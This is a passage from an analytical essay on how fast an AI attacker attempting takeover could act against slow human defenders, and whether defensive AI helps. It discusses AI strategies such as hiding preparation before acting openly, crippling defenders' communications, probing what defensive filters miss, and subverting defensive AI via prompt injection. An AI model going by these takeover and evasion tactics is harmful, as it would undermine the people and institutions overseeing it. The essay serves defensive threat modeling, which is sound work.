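| 50 times faster | 41 days | 2 |
| 1,000 times faster | 40 days | 2 |

Thinking 50 times faster makes the whole operation only about 2.4 times faster. Going from 50 times to 1,000 times saves little more than a day, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting. The defenders lose five of their seven turns, which is serious, but they can still respond, see what happens and respond again.

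Suppose an AI attacker needs six hours to complete a purely digital step, such as taking over a company's network. Defenders who need two weeks to respond get no turns in that time. Human attackers working at one-fiftieth of the AI's speed would need 300 hours, or more than 37 days at eight hours a day, which would give the same defenders two turns. Defenders who can respond in seven hours would also be too late to prevent the AI's takeover, but they could start repairs much sooner.

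The effect of speed depends on the phase of the conflict. Speed can be decisive while an attacker is breaking into computers and moving between them, because only defenses that are already in place can work in time. It matters less when the attacker has to build machines, obtain spare parts or get people to obey it, because humans then have time to meet, change their minds and try something else.

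The phases also affect each other. If the six-hour step disables the defenders' phones and records, each of their later decisions might take three weeks instead of two, leaving them only one full turn in the remaining 41 days. This is what Boyd meant by stretching out the adversary's time. The step might also remove the defenders' best options and make their later turns worth little, as happened to the French after the Germans crossed the Meuse.

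Defenders can make some decisions before an attack. A data center's night manager who already has permission to cut the power can act within minutes, even if the company's board would need two weeks to agree. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends helping people understand the challenges early, so that they need less time to catch up at crucial moments. Such preparation works only for situations somebody has foreseen.

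### Can a fast attacker avoid the waiting?

An attacker can wait for several things at once, so the order in which things have to happen can matter more than thinking speed. Suppose the 40 days are four waits of ten days each. If each wait depends on the one before, they take 40 days however clever the attacker is. If they can run two at a time, they take 20 days, the operation takes about 21 days, and the defenders get one turn. If all four can run together, the operation takes about 11 days and the defenders get no turns.

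Amodei makes a similar point about biology. He thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. An AI attacker with many copies could assign one to each task. But four suppliers, four payments and four sets of helpers in the same week are more likely to attract attention than one of each. Some tasks also have to happen in order, such as receiving a machine and then installing it.

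The attacker could instead do its waiting before the defenders know there is a conflict. Suppose the defenders spend one day of their two-week cycle noticing a change and the other 13 interpreting it, deciding and acting. If the attacker stays hidden for 30 days, the defenders first respond on day 43, after the 41-day operation is over. Ordinary orders for computers or factory equipment might not look suspicious, and if the attacker had placed them a year earlier, everything would already have been delivered.

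The early work might also need little from the physical world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that AI systems could improve themselves through software research while avoiding most physical bottlenecks, such as the time needed to build factories. The result would be a data center full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Human institutions would have had little practice with anything similar.

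This is a strong reply to the 100-day example, but it works only for waiting that the attacker can do in secret. An attacker can't rehearse people's reactions to an open attack, so if its plan depends on them, it has to do some of its waiting after the attack begins. Physical delays could also shrink over time. Amodei points out that AI systems might take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build their own, and he expects intelligence to find ways around many bottlenecks in the long run. As more of the economy is automated, an attacker would have to wait for fewer people.

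### When speed causes mistakes

A side that moves quickly can lose track of its own forces. The coalition had planned seven to ten days for the heavy units of its western attack to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard, while the Marines expected to reach Kuwait City in three. When the Iraqis showed signs of leaving early, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, started the heavy units' attack ahead of schedule. But one corps stopped for the night, and by the fourth day Schwarzkopf didn't know where his leading forces were, and much of the Republican Guard escaped. Watts notes that the offensive lasted only 100 hours, which left no time to check whether reports from the front were accurate.

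An AI could read such reports far faster than Schwarzkopf's staff, but it would still need someone or something to send accurate ones. Suppose it makes one decision an hour and the results of each take ten days to arrive. It will have made 240 decisions before it learns whether the first was right. If they all rest on the same wrong assumption, it may have to undo most of them, and it may not be able to if other people have already seen the results.

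An AI that can act quickly can also choose to wait. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* distinguishes acting rapidly from acting recklessly, and Grant Hammond's introduction to Boyd's slides explains that rapidity includes knowing when to slow down. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person has the equivalent of 500 days to check its plan and prepare for each possible result while it waits ten days for the actual one. This should prevent many of the mistakes that humans make when hurried, though not those that come from missing information.

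An AI attacker that waits ten days for each important result gives slow defenders most of a decision cycle every time, but if it doesn't wait, it has to base its next steps on guesses. It largely avoids this choice inside a computer network, where a password works or fails within a second. But it may not know for days whether a general has believed a forged order. The attacker can therefore use its speed most safely in digital work, where human defenders also have the least time to respond.

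## Can defenders reduce their friction by using AI?

Human defenders have the least time to respond to attacks inside a computer network, but they could use AI systems to watch their networks, look for flaws and draft repairs at roughly the attacker's speed. How much this would help depends on which of the defenders' delays AI can remove.

At Equifax, for example, an AI with access to the company's networks might well have found the forgotten application within a day. It couldn't have settled which executive was responsible for security, or made the company act on the earlier audit. AI mainly speeds up searching, analyzing and drafting. People still have to agree on who has authority, whether to trust a finding and how much disruption to accept, unless they hand those decisions to the AI too.

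Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks takeover forecasts underrate how much AI could help defenders because they assume a future attacker would face institutions as slow as today's. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Critics reply that a country that survives a first strike, for instance because its power grid resists hacking, could still lose to an enormous robot army.

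Buterin is right that defenders' technology would improve too, but he assumes that the second-strongest AI is on the humans' side and that building owners let it in.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. Two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their machine's services stopped working.

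| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine | 28% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services available | 24% |
| Patched a flaw, kept services available and let no intruder in | 15% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when patching one flaw counted as success. Their lead disappeared when they also had to keep services running, partly because agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Attackers were ahead by the strictest standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

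Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers, but the evidence is fairly weak because the sample was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and 15 minutes may have been too short for longer attacks.

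In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used larger simulated networks and got results more favorable to defenders. Depending on the scenario, the attacking agent's success ranged from 41 to 100 percent on undefended networks and from 0 to 55 percent against AI defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, the agent captured all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attack to about a third of its speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent.

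On the company network, a smaller model that an organization could run on its own computers detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did. But it never replaced the compromised passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. On Watts's two measures, the small model did very well on cycle time but ended up with no options.

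### Where the contests leave out delay

The defending agents in these tests could act as soon as they had decided what to do. In the Hack The Box matches, they started with the administrator's password, while the attacking agents had only the opponent's network address. In one arrangement that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, a single defending agent had full control of every machine. The agents didn't need a manager's approval to restart a machine, and a failed repair didn't cut a hospital off from its records.

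Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their matches leave out the slow patching in real organizations. They suggest adding obstacles such as staged approvals and conflicts between programs to later tests. Until someone runs such tests, the matches are mainly evidence of how well AI does the technical work of defense.

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing delay matters. Defenders need 40 days to fix a flaw, with 10 days of technical work and 30 spent waiting for approvals, suppliers and a convenient time to restart machines. An attacker needs 45 days to exploit the same flaw, with 40 days of technical work and 5 of waiting.

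| | Defenders finish after | Attacker finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 40 days | 45 days |
| AI does both sides' technical work 10 times faster | 31 days | 9 days |
| The same, with the defenders' waiting cut to 5 days | 6 days | 9 days |

When both sides use the same AI, the defenders go from winning narrowly to losing badly, because most of their delay is waiting, which AI alone doesn't shorten. If they also cut the waiting, they win again. An organization that buys defensive AI but keeps its old approval process could end up worse off against attackers who also use AI.

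In the mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders can keep attacks under control only if they both discover flaws and patch them faster than attacks multiply, so speeding up only one of the two may achieve little. In a numerical example, AI sped up both attack and defense, but defenders still discovered flaws too slowly, and the number of attacks, previously limited, grew without limit. Open-source maintainers have the opposite problem, since AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

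### Can AI do the repairs as well?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition to test whether AI could find and patch software flaws. In the final, seven AI systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. Cybersecurity Dive reported lower rates, 77 and 61 percent, because it used DARPA's original count of 70 planted flaws.

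These are the combined results of all seven systems, and no single system did as well. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and records of the final in *SoK* and found that reliability had largely decided the ranking. The winner scored 393 points and the runner-up 219, mostly because the winner kept running after its closest rivals had stopped. Another system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Such failures are friction in Clausewitz's narrow sense, even though the systems ran without people. About half the planted flaws were within reach of standard techniques, and a system that only applied those techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

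Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI tools proof of each flaw and had them write patches. Two human reviewers checked the patches that had passed every automatic test, and rejected 38 percent of one tool's and 46 percent of the other's. Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and a few added new bugs. The AI models cost about $340 to run, while the human review took two person-weeks. The models were from early 2025. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to check their patches to find out how many.

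### What happened when large firms got a better model

Project Glasswing overwhelmed many volunteer maintainers with reports, but it seems to have worked better inside large companies. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 large American organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, that got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't use the model, from six months before the April 2026 launch to six months after.

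Relative to the Chinese firms, the organizations with access published about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 more each per month. The number that their own staff found rose from about 4 a month to 32. The increase included serious flaws and ones that no automatic test could confirm. The organizations took no longer than before to fix flaws that an outside program reported.

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that it did here. The share of these organizations' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using when the organization published them.

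This is the best evidence so far that AI can help defenders outside a contest, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws exploited compared with other large non-Chinese firms. If firms publish 120 percent more flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share exploited falls by 55 percent even though nobody is safer. The defenders also had a head start because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and they might not have one against an AI attacker.

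The large organizations may have coped better than the volunteers because they have paid staff and control their own code. But they may also have a backlog that the public can't see. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra publications a month. Mosk also measured when companies released fixes, but organizations that adopt defenses late would still have been slow to install them.

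Countries can be latecomers too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the argument about poorly resourced organizations to states, and warns that their access to frontier AI can be revoked. A government that had built its defenses around a foreign model could lose those defenses in a political dispute.

### How quickly can a large institution adopt AI?

Resisting an attempt to take power would involve soldiers, police and factories as well as software. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on interviews and Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. According to an official, image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding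 Claude raised it to 5,000.

Steckler finds that AI made the air strikes much faster and larger, but that this brought no strategic success and didn't change how America fights. The strikes averaged about 340 a day, so the speed of processing targets probably didn't limit the campaign. Human defenders could likewise sort alerts far faster without getting any closer to agreeing on a response.

Steckler attributes slow adoption partly to military culture. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Some units later deployed without the Shadows because better drones were available, but the Army kept the program until 2025. Officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report that the pairing didn't work.

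Politics and industry add delays that the armed forces can't remove on their own. Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone. The Replicator program was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. American drone makers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.

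Institutions sometimes move much faster. A small company got a contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects that a total war against a comparable enemy would remove most barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. Retraining forces and reorganizing supply might also take longer than the war allowed.

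Drones are among the hardest cases, and Steckler notes that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and spread. The study therefore probably overstates how long defenders would take to adopt AI for protecting networks. It is a better guide to how long adoption would take in the physical world, where defenders also have more time.

### A defender has to obey the law

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that a defensive AI must obey the law and its owners, while an AI attacker need not. That difference would remain even if everyone adopted defensive AI. Suppose a bank's AI traces an attack to a rented server abroad. It might break into the server and shut it down within a minute, but the bank could be liable for the intrusion. The attacker can meanwhile pay for its next server with stolen money.

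Others extend the argument by asking who would operate the defensive AI. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal powers beyond them. The police can act only within their own territory, and usually only after someone has broken a law. An attacker that gained influence only by persuading people and buying things might never give them a reason to intervene. An army can act abroad, but the country where the attacker's server is located may regard this as an act of war. The owner of a dangerous AI might also insist that it was harmless, or want it to take power.

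Obeying the law also gives defenders advantages. They can openly hire staff, buy computers and share what they know about the attacker, while an AI attacker has to steal or disguise much of what it uses. Defenders can also ask the government for help, and it can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer.

Whether the need for legal permission outweighs the defenders' greater resources probably depends on whether people have recognized the attack. While they are still arguing over whether there is one, defenders lose time getting permission, and few of them have reason to pool resources. Once officials accept that an attack is under way, they can use emergency powers and call on far more people and computers than a hidden attacker could. The law therefore slows defenders most in the early phase, when a fast attacker is also most dangerous.

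Governments could change the law in advance to let defensive AIs do more. But this would make a defensive AI more dangerous if it malfunctioned, and make it harder to tell defensive AIs from attackers. If defensive AIs routinely broke into other people's computers, a break-in would no longer make an AI suspicious, and an attacker could pass for one of them.

### The friction that delegation adds

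Gardner's point that new technology reduces some friction and adds more elsewhere also applies to defensive AI. Another article on military technology, *1+1 ≠ 2*, uses "digital friction" to mean the unforeseen resistance that carefully engineered systems meet in war. When defenders delegate work to AI, much of the new friction comes from checking that work.

Checking work usually takes far longer than producing it. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but wrong security report in seconds that experts may then spend hours or days reviewing. Attackers can also hide new flaws in the repairs they offer to overworked maintainers. The paper cites research finding that such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and that automated defenses caught only about 62 percent of them.

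*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model in which reviewers have limited capacity, and predicts that defenders who have humans review every alert the AI flags will not detect as many attacks as they could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI flags 1,000 events a day and the staff can examine 100. If they examine every event in order, the queue grows by 900 a day, and after ten days a new alert waits about three months. They would do better to examine the 100 that most need human judgment, but the AI would probably choose those 100.

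*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the danger in this. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the AI recommends it. In the triage trap, the AI has already filtered out the alternatives, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left. Telling commanders to be more skeptical doesn't help much, because they don't know what is missing.

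Opponents can also learn what the AI filters out. Talbert took part in an exercise in which an AI watched hotel cameras for a particular person. The target left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The AI ranked that camera's pictures below more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the recording and recognized the target's uneven walk. An AI attacker could test a defensive system in the same way if it could find out which of its own actions never reached a human.

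Talbert's remedy is to add some friction on purpose. Armies could require their systems to show competing explanations and other options, and to hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The person who finds a target shouldn't be the one who authorizes the strike, and whoever authorizes it should first give a one-sentence reason. Talbert would relax these rules for missile defense, where seconds matter, and keep them for decisions whose consequences can't be reversed. Defenders who followed this advice would act more slowly than they could, but they would be harder to steer into a disastrous mistake.

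None of these rules would be enough if the defensive AI were working for the attacker. An attacker may be able to subvert it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the AI reads. The defensive AI might also be a copy of the attacker, or a closely related model with the same blind spots or unwanted aims. Giving it more control reduces the time defenders lose to approvals but increases the damage it could do if it turned against them.

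Defenders could limit the risk by having models from different developers check each other, and by letting an AI take only steps that people can reverse. But each precaution reduces the speed that made the AI worth using. If two models disagree about whether to disconnect a power station, a human has to decide, and may have to wait for a minister's approval.
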